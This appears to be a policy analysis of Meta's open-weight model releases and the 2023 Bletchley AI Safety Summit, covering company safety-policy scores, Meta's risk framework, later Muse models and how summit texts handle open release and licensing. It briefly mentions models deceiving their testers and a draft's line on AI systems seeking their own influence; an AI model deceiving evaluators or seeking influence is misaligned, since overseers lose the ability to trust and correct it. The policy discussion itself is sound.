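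Meta then defended open release in general in the document, saying that its thousands of open-source releases had helped it and other developers build safer systems because many contributors can find problems faster. Its count included more than a thousand models and frameworks under non-commercial licences, which are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard. Meta also conceded that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences".

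That concession shows that Meta's official position in 2023 was not that developers should publish everything. Meta did not say which models it had in mind, or whether it would hold one back because it was dangerous, was commercially valuable or contained private data.

Meta's promise about security depends on the same unstated choice, because it protects the public from a dangerous model only if Meta decides not to publish the weights. Meta said it would treat the *unreleased* weights of frontier models as core intellectual property, restrict them to staff who needed them for their work, and run a programme to detect insider threats. It was reasonable to leave out published weights, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

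Meta's answer names no capability or level of risk at which it would stop training, delay a release or keep the weights private. It could have said, for example, that it would not publish the weights of any model that could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. Only Anthropic had published a policy of that kind by then, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still preparing theirs. The missing threshold mattered more in Meta's case, though, because Meta could not restrict a model after publishing its weights, as a company that offers a model through an API can.

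### How reviewers ranked the policies

The day it published the companies' answers, the UK also published 42 practices that it thought frontier developers should consider. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the two for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Fifteen people, including AI safety researchers, regulation specialists and forecasters, scored the companies. Each company got two points for a practice that its policy clearly met, one for a practice that it might meet and none for a practice that it failed to meet, up to a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

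| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy for scaling up capabilities |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of weights; preventing and monitoring misuse |

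Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that Meta's low marks touched on the "emotive debate" about open release. Some of the practices require that a developer can see how people use its model and can change or withdraw it, which Meta could not do with Llama 2, so the ranking partly measured how closed a company was. A defender of open models could fairly reply that the UK had written the practices for models that stay under their developer's control.

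That reply explains only part of the gap. Meta scored about 40 points, Amazon 49 and Anthropic 69. Meta could have matched Amazon by fully meeting about five more practices, and open release might make that many difficult to meet. Matching Anthropic would have taken about fifteen. Some of what Meta lacked had nothing to do with openness, since any developer can write down in advance which capabilities would make it stop.

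The other companies' scores also have limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and invited criticism. They scored what each company had written, so a firm could do well by promising things it never did. Every company met the practice on research to advance AI safety, which made the reviewers suspect that the UK had worded it too vaguely. No company had a plan to roll back or withdraw a model quickly in the worst cases of misuse. The closed labs were able to do this but had not explained how they would.

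Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Matthew Gray separately ranked the same six companies. Both put Meta last by a wide margin. Soares put Anthropic first, while Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Gray had the impression that Meta believed in open source and had resisted the government's questions in several places.

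Soares wants to halt frontier AI development indefinitely. He considered none of the policies adequate and thought that publishing weights already did more harm than good, so he probably wouldn't have ranked any answer from Meta highly. The Leverhulme scores are more informative for a neutral reader, because the scorers only had to decide whether a policy matched the government's list.

Meta did badly again in a later review that looked at more than policy documents. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that Meta received an F in the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, which used 42 indicators of responsible conduct. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, LeCun's opponent in the argument of 29 October 2023. But the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024) described the marks as low for all six developers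 reviewed.

### What the testing statement meant for open weights

The UK government's statement on safety testing, which covers Meta and Mistral AI as well as the closed labs, calls for tests before and after deployment. The tests should check for harmful capabilities, especially ones that affect national security, the safety of the population or society at large.

Each government's role in outside evaluation covered models developed in its own country, so the United States would handle Meta's models and France would handle Mistral AI's. Every government was still responsible for protecting its own citizens from models made elsewhere. Governments also planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be used, which for a downloadable model could be almost any country.

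The statement was non-binding. It set no deadline or pass mark, and no company promised in it to hand over a model. Meta could have published its next set of weights without showing them to any government and without breaking any commitment it had made there. Its participation is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its views, but it does show that Meta was willing to publicly support the idea that outsiders should test models before release.

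The participants did not distinguish between open and closed models, although the timing of a test matters much more when the weights will be public. Suppose a developer gives government testers its finished model two weeks before launch, and on the tenth day they discover that, after a little fine-tuning, the model can help a criminal break into company networks. A closed lab could launch on schedule, block such requests and prevent outsiders from fine-tuning the model. An open-weight developer would have four days to decide whether to postpone the launch or publish anyway. Governments would therefore need access to open-weight models earlier for their tests to make a difference.

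The testers would also have more work, because they would have to account for the altered versions of the model that Seger and colleagues warned about. After release, though, openness helps them, because anyone with enough computing power can examine published weights for as long as they like, while outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 without needing any promises from their Chinese developers, who had made none at Bletchley.

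### From Bletchley to Meta's own thresholds

In the year and a half after the summit, Meta promoted open AI and also accepted more of the frontier-safety agenda. It launched the AI Alliance with IBM in December 2023. In May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul.

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which named catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and set three levels of risk. Its answer to the UK had included neither.

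| Level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Make possible a dangerous step that would not otherwise happen, with no adequate way to reduce the risk | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |
| High | Give significant help towards that step without making it possible | Keep the model from release, with access for a core research team |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release it, with safeguards that depend on how |

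The outcomes include a fully automated break-in at a company whose network has up-to-date security, and a small group with little or moderate skill making a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta said it would test models in the form it planned to release them and account for tools an attacker might add. A model could therefore be safe enough for an API but too dangerous to publish, as Seger and colleagues had argued in 2023.

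Meta had accepted in writing that some models should stay unreleased because of what they could do. It also wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, and argued that this helped outside experts check its judgement of the risks.

The framework leaves Meta a lot of discretion, however. It sets no numerical limits, because Meta considered the science of evaluation too immature for them, and senior managers make the final decision. With both this framework and the marginal-risk test, each company could also wait for another to release a dangerous model and then release a similar one without crossing its own threshold. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical level only if the dangerous step would not happen "without this particular model". If a rival had already published a model that could break into a well-defended network, an equally capable model from Meta might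 not count as critical. Meta likewise left out any outcome that people could already achieve with existing tools.

The catastrophic outcomes all involve people misusing a model for cyber attacks, fraud, or chemical and biological weapons, and none involves loss of control. Meta mentioned deception by a model only as a possible source of unreliable test results. The company still agreed with LeCun about loss of control.

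### Open and closed Muse models

Starting in the summer of 2025, Meta rebuilt its AI work and named its new models Muse. By October 2026 it was publishing the weights of some and keeping others private.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | Weights published |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Weights private; Meta would not say if it would publish them |
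| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Through Meta's API and its coding service |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights published |

When Meta released Muse Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called on the United States to lower barriers to open models so they could better compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He promised more open releases soon. Three weeks later, the company would not say whether Muse Spark 1.3 would be an open release, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

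The October releases came three days apart. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the two Wonder models as the company's most capable and offered developers access, but did not mention a download. Meta then published a model with 816 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the largest Llama 2 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model uses only 42 billion parameters at a time and can run on two desktop computers.

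PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identified Muse Spark Open as version 1.2, so it was older than the version Meta had released in September and less capable than Muse Wonder. In effect, Meta kept its best models behind an API and published an earlier but still very capable one. This resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, though it would also make sense for a company that wanted to sell access to its best product.

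Meta gave the open model extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Meta also said the model had passed release criteria based on a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Only tests on altered versions of the model could show whether the extra training makes its safeguards harder to remove.

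The licence has changed too. Users of Muse Spark Open may train other, smaller models from it, which Llama 2's licence did not allow, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. But a business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past year needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. This limit affects many ordinary cloud companies that want to host the model for others, whereas the old limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies.

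### How firm was Meta's position?

Meta has consistently argued that developers should decide whether to release their models openly. In 2023 Clegg wanted the law to regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, and in 2026 Zuckerberg was still asking the government to remove barriers to open models. Meta was always more flexible about its own releases. It had told the UK that some models did not suit an open licence, and it later set a level of risk above which it would not release a model. Keeping Muse Wonder's weights private does not contradict either position.

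Meta's decision to hold back its most powerful models fits less well with LeCun's broader argument before the summit that open platforms protect against a few companies controlling AI. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted in October 2026 that Zuckerberg had made a similar argument against concentration. If that is the main reason for openness, the most powerful models are the ones that most need to be open. A firm believer in openness could answer that publishing a slightly older model still gives everybody else a strong alternative. That answer depends on Meta continuing to publish, which neither its statements at Bletchley nor its later framework requires.

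## What do the summit's documents say about open models?

Meta's framework governs only what Meta publishes. The governments at Bletchley could have addressed what every developer publishes, but their Declaration, which the UK government published on 1 November 2023, does not mention open-source AI, open-weight models or licensing. The word "open" occurs once, where the signatories promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions.

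Some of the phrases they agreed on would still affect a developer that releases weights. The UK also wrote about open models in four documents of its own, two from the week before the summit and two from the summit.

### What a "particularly strong responsibility" would involve

The signatories placed this responsibility on everyone who develops frontier AI, especially those whose systems are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". They expected developers to meet it through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The responsibility comes from building the capabilities, so it applies however a developer releases them. If Meta had trained a model as capable as GPT-4, it would have had the same responsibility as OpenAI, whether or not it published the weights.

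In the Declaration, the responsibility for "ensuring" safety could mean either taking every reasonable precaution before release or keeping a model safe for as long as people use it. Meta could take such precautions as well as any other developer, but no open-weight developer can promise lasting safety, because strangers will run and alter copies of the model.

It is also unclear who counts as the developer once other people change a model. If someone downloads a powerful model, fine-tunes it to find security flaws and publishes the result, responsibility could pass to that person, stay with the original company or fall on both. The signatories wrote that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which gives some support to holding both responsible. The problem is smaller with a closed model, since the company usually hosts any altered versions itself.

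The signatories also encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. An open-weight developer can do little of this monitoring, but the governments asked for transparency about plans, not for results. A developer could meet that request by explaining which kinds of monitoring it cannot do.

The Declaration's definition of frontier AI includes certain narrow systems, so the responsibility may extend to some people who had little to do with the dispute over Llama 2. In its October discussion paper, the UK government noted that developers often open-source biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins and other biological agents, and that this makes safeguards difficult. Its diagram of the summit's scope includes dangerous narrow AI but excludes "sub-frontier foundation models". A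 university laboratory that published an advanced protein-design tool might therefore have had a stronger responsibility under the Declaration than Meta had for Llama 2.

### "Pro-innovation and proportionate"

The signatories agreed that countries "should consider the importance of" a pro-innovation and proportionate approach to governance and regulation. This is a weak commitment, since a government can consider the importance of such an approach without adopting it.

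Defenders of open models could still cite the words "pro-innovation" and "proportionate". The UK's discussion paper had called open release "essential for innovation", so a pro-innovation government would need a good reason to restrict it. A proportionate rule imposes a burden that matches the danger, which counts against placing the same burden on volunteers as on a company with a $200 million model.

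Proportionality can also justify strict rules. If a model could help an untrained person make a weapon, and nobody could recall it after release, a government might consider a licence proportionate. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, a position compatible with the Declaration's wording.

The Declaration then allows countries to classify risks according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". One country could require a licence to publish powerful weights while another imposed no restrictions on developers, and both would be consistent with the text. The Declaration also lists "regulation" among the matters that need attention, alongside fairness, privacy and human oversight, but does not specify what kind.

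The Declaration neither commits governments to licensing, as critics feared it would, nor protects open models. The signatories also left out a worry that LeCun, Mozilla and Bengio shared, that a few companies might end up controlling AI. They wrote about narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, but not about competition between developers.

### The roundtable notes

The UK government published its notes on the first day's eight roundtables "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". Open models appear in the points recorded for three sessions and in the description of a fourth.

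The fullest comment on open models is in the notes from Roundtable 2, on unpredictable leaps in AI capabilities, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The notes say that "open access models" provide transparency and enable research, but that a dangerous one is "impossible to withdraw" after release. They describe misuse as a particular concern and call for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

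Participants in the same session also noted that models can connect to other systems in so many combinations that developers struggle to anticipate the results before release. This makes the concern about withdrawal more serious, because developers need to be able to respond to any surprises after release, and open-weight developers give up that ability. The group called for rigorous testing "in secure conditions", with no tests skipped because of a model's potential benefits. The session notes contain no proposal to ban or license open release.

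Roundtable 7, chaired by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered what countries should do together. Participants expected many more countries to host frontier systems soon, "including open-source models which can quickly spread". People who fear misuse will read that as a warning, though it may please those who fear an American monopoly. Such spread also exposes a weakness in national licensing, because if one country refuses a licence and another allows the release, people in the first can download the model. The group's priorities for the next year did not include controls on release. They were a shared understanding of frontier AI, coordinated research and evaluations, and wider access to the benefits.

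Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired Roundtable 8, on the role of scientists. "We need to discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly," the notes read, "and model size matters in that discussion." The remark about size presumably means that releasing a small model raises fewer concerns than releasing a huge one. If so, most volunteer projects would have little to worry about.

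Some of that session's other points would be much harder on open developers. Participants wanted safer kinds of model with "non-removable off switches". Anyone with the weights of a 2023 model could run them on their own software and leave the switch out, so a strict requirement would have ruled out open release. Participants also thought the burden of proving safety should stay with the "vendors" of AI. It is less clear who the vendor is when a developer gives a model away and other firms host it than when a company sells access. The same notes include a warning against a concentration of power like the one on the internet, which was one of LeCun's main arguments for openness.

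Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI chaired Roundtable 6, on national policy. The session's description lists "licensing, and approaches to open-source AI models" among the topics, but none of the six points in the summary mentions licensing or open models.

Instead, the summary describes regulation and innovation as going "hand in hand". Its examples of rules that can encourage innovation are product safety laws and sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. LeCun had himself accepted product rules. But the notes do not show that policymakers rejected licensing. They may have run out of time, or failed to agree on anything that Finlay and the UK wanted to publish.

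Participants in other sessions discussed strong controls, but the notes do not show them applying these to open models. At Roundtable 3, on loss of control, participants thought that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. They added that such measures would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading them.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired Roundtable 5, where participants described company policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation. They also wanted frontier developers to share data on how people use their systems, but the publisher of a downloadable model mostly lacks this data.

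### The Chair's Summary

On the second day, the UK government published its overall account of the summit. It lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and wanted to return to at later meetings. In the sixth item, the UK recorded a debate about open-source models, which "might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency", including by spreading safety techniques. The UK did not say who had argued what or which side it found more convincing, and the item proposes no actual policy.

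The first two items matter more to anyone worried about licensing. Under the first, "multiple participants" suggested that governments would eventually need to put the companies' voluntary commitments on "a legal or regulatory footing". Such a law could avoid licensing by requiring a company to test its models and report the results but letting it decide whether to release them.

The wording of such a law would matter a great deal to open developers, though. In July, many leading companies had promised to secure their model weights. Meta applied its promise only to weights it had not released. A law that required every frontier developer to secure its weights, without that qualification, would make open release illegal, perhaps unintentionally.

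The second item is the suggestion that governments should, in some circumstances, presume that models are dangerous and require proof of safety before deployment. This would amount to licensing if a government agency judged the proof, but it would be a weaker rule if the developer or an independent tester did. The UK did not record who would judge the proof or how many people supported the idea.

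It recorded two versions of the suggestion. Under the first, governments would apply the principle to the models of the time. Under the second, they would apply it only to models above certain capability thresholds. The first would have been a severe change for Meta and Mistral AI, which would have had to prove the safety of new models weaker than GPT-4, but it could not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. The second resembles Altman's proposal to the Senate and would have exempted most open models, at least for a while.

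Either version would leave open what a developer must prove. The fourth item on the UK's list suggests that governments could set a standard for how often a machine may fail. Suppose the limit is one dangerous answer in 10,000 attempts, and a model passes with one in 20,000. The developer publishes the weights, and within a week someone fine-tunes a copy that gives a dangerous answer almost every time. If the regulator tests only the original, it will have approved a model that people can easily make dangerous. If it tests the worst version an outsider could make, the open model fails, while the same model behind an API may pass.

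Other items would be easier for open developers to accept. One is that any AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". This differs from the idea at Roundtable 8 because the duty would apply to a particular use. The operator of a power station could build a switch around an open model, as it could around any other software. Another item is that governments should test models early in training, which would give an open-weight developer more time to fix a problem before publishing the model.

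The UK also noted, in a passage about skills and infrastructure near the end of the document, that participants had discussed "the risks of market concentration" and monopoly. It did not connect the subject with open models, though LeCun had.

### The two October papers

The discussion paper, published on 25 October, covers the dangers of open release that Seger and colleagues had set out, but it is also the most favourable to openness of the summit documents. In it, the UK government called open release essential for innovation and for wider research into AI safety. The government also made a point against closed models that people seldom raised in the public argument. Open models generally have fewer reliable safeguards, but using a closed model through an API takes less skill and fewer resources, so it could let less capable people misuse AI.

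The paper also repeats some of the critics' suspicions. A footnote to the passage on market power mentions concerns about regulatory capture. The UK also warned that watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made content, might require new standards bodies involving the major companies, which could concentrate power further. With this warning, the government applied a small-scale version of the entrenchment argument to a safety measure.

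In Annex A, the UK government observed more bluntly that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' incentives were "highly likely to influence" what their leaders said. It also described closed models as "intrinsically less transparent". These remarks are consistent with LeCun's argument, although the government was writing about claims of rapid progress, not about requests for licences.

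The UK did not propose licensing in either text. In the main paper, it noted that some other technologies with wide effects have dedicated regulators and certification regimes. In the annex, it gave "approval processes" as an example of a measure that could manage future risks, without saying who would approve what. It expected open-source models to pose "different regulatory challenges" from frontier ones, but did not describe them in its summary.

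*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published two days later, is more practical. In it, the UK government set out the stages by which a developer might put a model into use:

- further training;
- small-scale deployment, such as use within the company;
- large-scale deployment, such as public release through an API;
- the addition of tools or internet access;
- "irreversible deployment", for which its example is open-sourcing.

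The UK advised developers to use small-scale or reversible forms of deployment before large-scale or irreversible ones. An open-weight developer could follow this advice by offering a model through an API for some months, watching for problems, and then publishing the weights. This would delay open release without ruling it out.

The UK also asked developers to acknowledge that some models might be riskier to release as open source, even after attempts to make them safe. It added that the benefits to researchers, including safety researchers, "may in some cases outweigh these potential risks". It recommended giving outside testers access to versions without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune them. Both would show what someone who had downloaded a model could do with it.

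The chapter on misuse is the least suited to open developers. The UK admitted that they could not use many of the chapter's methods, but suggested that they could still try to enforce their licences. It had said two days earlier, in a footnote to the discussion paper, that people often disregard such licences.

Those contracts between developers and users are the only licences in *Emerging processes*. The UK suggested that developers tell governments about a model before training it, explain why the risk was acceptable, and inform them again before deployment if the model had crossed a risk threshold. It did not suggest that developers wait for permission. It cited *Frontier AI Regulation* once, in a footnote about training data, and not for that paper's ideas on licensing.

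The UK took advice on the document from several universities, think tanks and non-profit groups, including RAND, whose head had called for licensing, and Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Mozilla and EleutherAI are not on the list of advisers. But Meta saw the text before publication, because the UK shared it with the companies that were publishing their safety policies.

### Authority and silence

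The documents differ in who endorsed them. For example, dozens of people shaped the roundtable discussions, but no government had to agree to the notes. The table lists the Declaration first and the background papers last.

| Document | Author | Status | On open models | On licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union | Joint agreement between governments | Nothing | Nothing; countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach |
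| Chair's Summary, 2 November | UK, as chair | The UK's account of the discussions | One item of eight: they "might pose particular risks" but "might also promote innovation" | No mention of the word; items on legal footing and on proof of safety before deployment |
| Roundtable summaries, 1 November | UK, after discussion with each chair | Notes; expressly not UK policy | "Impossible to withdraw", but useful for research; can "quickly spread"; discuss "not too heatedly" | A listed topic of Roundtable 6, missing from its summary |
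| *Emerging processes*, 27 October | UK, with outside advice | List of practices for companies to consider; not policy that they must follow | "Irreversible deployment", with benefits that may outweigh the risks | No proposal; developers would inform governments, not ask permission |
| Discussion paper and Annex A, 25 October | UK | Background research; not government policy | Permanent and open to misuse, but "essential for innovation" | No proposal; Annex A mentions "approval processes" as a possible measure |

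The summit's more authoritative texts contain less about open models. Length is part of the reason, since the Declaration has little more than 1,000 words and each October paper is many times longer. But the roundtable notes are also short, and they mention open models several times. The UK government's statement on safety testing, which was backed by governments and companies, also makes no distinction between open and closed models.

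The references to open models become fewer and weaker from the discussion paper to the Chair's Summary to the Declaration. The discussion paper calls open release "essential" for innovation and warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is openly released. The Chair's Summary says only that open release "might" promote innovation and that open models might pose particular risks. The Declaration, which is the text the governments agreed on, includes neither the claim about innovation nor the warning. Anyone who cites Bletchley as a warning against open models, or as an endorsement of them, is therefore citing the UK's papers and notes.

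Licensing is an exception to this pattern. The suggestion closest to it, that governments should require proof of safety before deployment, appears in the Chair's Summary, which ranks above the October papers. The UK had far more room to discuss such an idea in those papers, but it recommended only that companies keep governments informed. The strongest version of the idea therefore came out of the talks at Bletchley, and the UK left it for later summits to take up.

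## Did the dispute shape the Declaration?

The UK wrote about open models at length a week before the summit, and people at Bletchley argued about them, yet the governments left them out of the Declaration. There are four plausible reasons:

- supporters of open models kept restrictions out of the text;
- the focus on frontier AI prevailed, so access to models never became a separate question;
- 28 countries with different interests could agree only on general language;
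- officials settled the text before the public quarrel reached its peak.

More than one of these could be true. The public evidence is mainly a press report on one leaked draft, remarks by ministers and participants, and testimony to Parliament from one of the summit's organisers.

### The leaked draft

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft dated 16 October that the UK had circulated to attendees. A separate document showed that officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October. Someone familiar with the matter told the reporters that the text could still change but the government was close to a final version.

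The governments therefore had the draft by 19 October, when the report appeared, and perhaps three days earlier. Some may have seen older versions too. Nobody has said whether "attendees" included companies. If it did, Meta and OpenAI could both have commented on the draft.

| Date in 2023 | The Declaration | The public argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Draft of 16 October | LeCun and Bengio clash over open-source platforms |
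| 19 October | Press reports on the draft | LeCun's interview with the Financial Times |
| 23 October | | Le Monde reports LeCun's warning about open release |
| 25 October | Target date for the final wording | |
| 29–31 October | | LeCun answers Tegmark; Hassabis and Hinton respond to the critics |
| 1 November | Publication | Mozilla's letter is circulating |

The passages Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft mention neither open models nor licensing. They did not publish the whole draft, so either subject could have come up elsewhere in it. The reporters would probably have mentioned a plan to license AI models, because it would have been big news, but they could more easily have passed over a sentence about open models.

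Officials did change the text after 16 October.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Frontier capabilities | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
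| How developers make and use AI | "must be" safe and responsible | "should be" safe and responsible |

The change to the passage on control matters most for this dispute. The draft described systems that might seek influence for themselves, an idea LeCun rejected. The final text stopped short of alluding to an AI takeover, according to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

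LeCun would presumably have preferred the new wording, but so would diplomats who thought the old wording sounded too much like science fiction. No public document shows who asked for the change. The change also doesn't affect whether a developer may publish its weights.

### What governments said about open models

Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, made the clearest statement in favour of open models. He had already praised what open source did for start-ups. *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a longer version of his remarks, taken from Politico, in which he also argued that AI had to spread to the developing world and that there was therefore "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". His position still allowed for restrictions, but he did not say what evidence would justify them.

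China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, went further and called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public "under open-source terms", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He presented this as a way to help developing countries. A Reuters report in the New Straits Times (2023) quoted him as saying that all countries had an "equal right to develop and use AI".

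Neither remark means China wanted developers to operate without controls. Matt Clifford, Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, later told MPs that China's existing rules were much stricter than anything in the West.

French finance minister Bruno Le Maire was worried about concentration, telling reporters at Bletchley that it would be "a failure for all of us" if one country had all the technology, companies and skills. He cited Nvidia, which he said had 92% of the market for AI chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *France’s Le Maire Says Nvidia’s AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023). These reports do not quote him on model weights.

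But France's position on openness was well established by then. President Emmanuel Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and French governments had for at least a decade treated open-source software as a route to independence from foreign technology, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. Jean-Noël Barrot's signature on Mozilla's letter was consistent with that policy.

The European Commission was mainly concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted any agreement between the countries to fit the Act. Its vice-president, Věra Jourová, said at the summit that she had come "to sell our AI Act". Neither report mentions her taking a position on open models.

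None of these officials publicly asked for limits on open release, but some scientists at the summit came much closer to doing so. Bengio told Reuters that developers could not openly release such powerful systems and still protect the public with the right guardrails. Yi Zeng, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, said his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from open-source software, but he wondered whether "the paradigm for open source can continue" for large AI models. Yi Zeng and Wu both came from China, so a delegation's position is a poor guide to the views of everyone from its country.

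### Did supporters of open models keep restrictions out?

To confirm that the dispute shaped the Declaration, a historian would want an early draft that restricted open release, an objection from Meta, Mistral AI or a sympathetic government, and a later draft without the restriction. None of these is public.

The best evidence comes from Clifford's testimony to a parliamentary committee on 8 November. The chair asked him where agreement on the communiqué or in the roundtables had been hardest to reach. Clifford would not describe the negotiations, but he named three themes on which big questions remained open, starting with open source. "It came up in the communiqué and the roundtables," he said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

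The published Declaration does not mention open source, so he presumably meant that people raised it during drafting. He did not say what they proposed. One government might have wanted to warn against releasing powerful weights, and supporters of openness may have stopped it. Or a government might have tried to include praise for openness and failed, which would make the omission a defeat for those supporters.

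Open-weight developers may also have had no restriction to defeat. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the department that organised the summit, told PoliticsHome the week before that governments should regulate on "measurable, observable evidence", not because they were worried that something might happen. Sunak had also argued against rushing to regulate. The host government was therefore unlikely to propose licences or a ban on publishing weights, whatever LeCun wrote.

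On 9 November, ministers told Parliament that talks in the weeks before the summit had let "a range of voices" help shape the main decisions, and that the government had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in the UK. But *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), which contains their statement, does not mention open models or identify any decision that changed as a result.

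The supporters of openness did not claim a victory. ITPro judged that Amanda Brock's case for open innovation did not appear to have won at the summit. Mozilla recalled in *Paris AI Action Summit* (February 2025) that at Bletchley "open source AI was framed as a risk". That account is one-sided, because the UK recorded benefits as well as risks, but Mozilla would hardly have given it if it thought its side had won.

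France is the government most likely to have resisted a restriction. However, its policy on openness predated the dispute by years, so any resistance may have had nothing to do with LeCun.

### Did the frontier framing leave no room for the question?

This explanation would be convincing if the drafts and negotiators' notes showed that nobody had raised open release as a separate issue, but Clifford's testimony suggests that somebody did. The UK had also listed approaches to open-source models as a topic for the roundtable on national policy.

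Clifford told the committee that one safety question was what powerful systems could do, who had access to them, and "how we limit that access to the appropriate extent". Treating access as part of safety soon leads to the question of downloadable weights.

A weaker version of the explanation, which is more persuasive, is that the governments based the text on what a model can do so they could discuss the most powerful models without saying how developers should release them. Under that approach, open release is one of several things that can make misuse easier, along with weak safeguards and stolen weights. The drafters could have mentioned it but didn't need to.

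LeCun disliked the approach for a related reason. Two days before the target date for the final wording, Piquard (2023) reported in Le Monde that LeCun thought a debate about future superintelligent systems and national security would threaten open innovation and the publication of models. The governments kept the frontier focus, but they did not go on to restrict open innovation or the publication of models, at least in the Declaration.

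### Could 28 countries have agreed on anything more specific?

Clifford said that the UK "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He was talking about British and American differences with China, not about open source, but the constraint applied to the whole text. He added that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began.

A sentence on open source in the Declaration would also have needed a definition of the term. Clifford told MPs that it meant making the full model available, including the training code. That definition would exclude a developer that published only its weights. Negotiators who understood the term differently could have spent days agreeing on a definition.

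The European Union had another reason to avoid specifics. Clifford pointed out that the Europeans were still debating whether and how the AI Act should regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. By accepting a position on open models at Bletchley, the Commission might have interfered with that negotiation.

Remarks by Wendy Hall, who sat in on the roundtables, support this explanation. She told Politico that there was "no real consensus" on open source. She saw both sides herself, comparing it to guns but warning against a ban. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, a commentary written after the summit, Hall (2023) suggested that vague long-term risks might bring countries together more easily than "fractious, seemingly intractable challenges". She was referring to the harms AI was already doing, but the description also fits open release well.

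However, the explanation has two gaps. Hall was describing a disagreement among participants, and there is no record of any government demanding limits on open models at the summit. The countries may have disagreed in private, but the public statements show only one side of the argument.

The governments could have agreed on a bland statement about open models. The UK's Chair's Summary, for example, says things about them that almost nobody would dispute. The signatories used equally cautious language about regulation, on which they also differed. Their differences are therefore a good explanation for why the Declaration has no rule on open models, but a weaker one for why it doesn't mention them at all.

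To close these gaps, somebody would have to publish both a draft with a sentence on open models and the comments that led officials to remove that sentence.

### Was the text finished too early?

The timing of the most famous exchanges strongly supports this explanation. LeCun answered Tegmark four days after the target date for the final wording. Mozilla's letter had only about 150 signatories on 2 November, by Wodecki's count, and the Declaration was already public by then. To respond to either, a government would have had to reopen a text that dozens of officials had been working on.

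The UK published the Declaration on the summit's first day, so the discussions there could have had little or no effect on it. Ciaran Martin's description of the event fits this. He wrote that the word "summit" can make Europeans think of exhausted leaders arguing over a text until four in the morning, but that Bletchley was more like a conference, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

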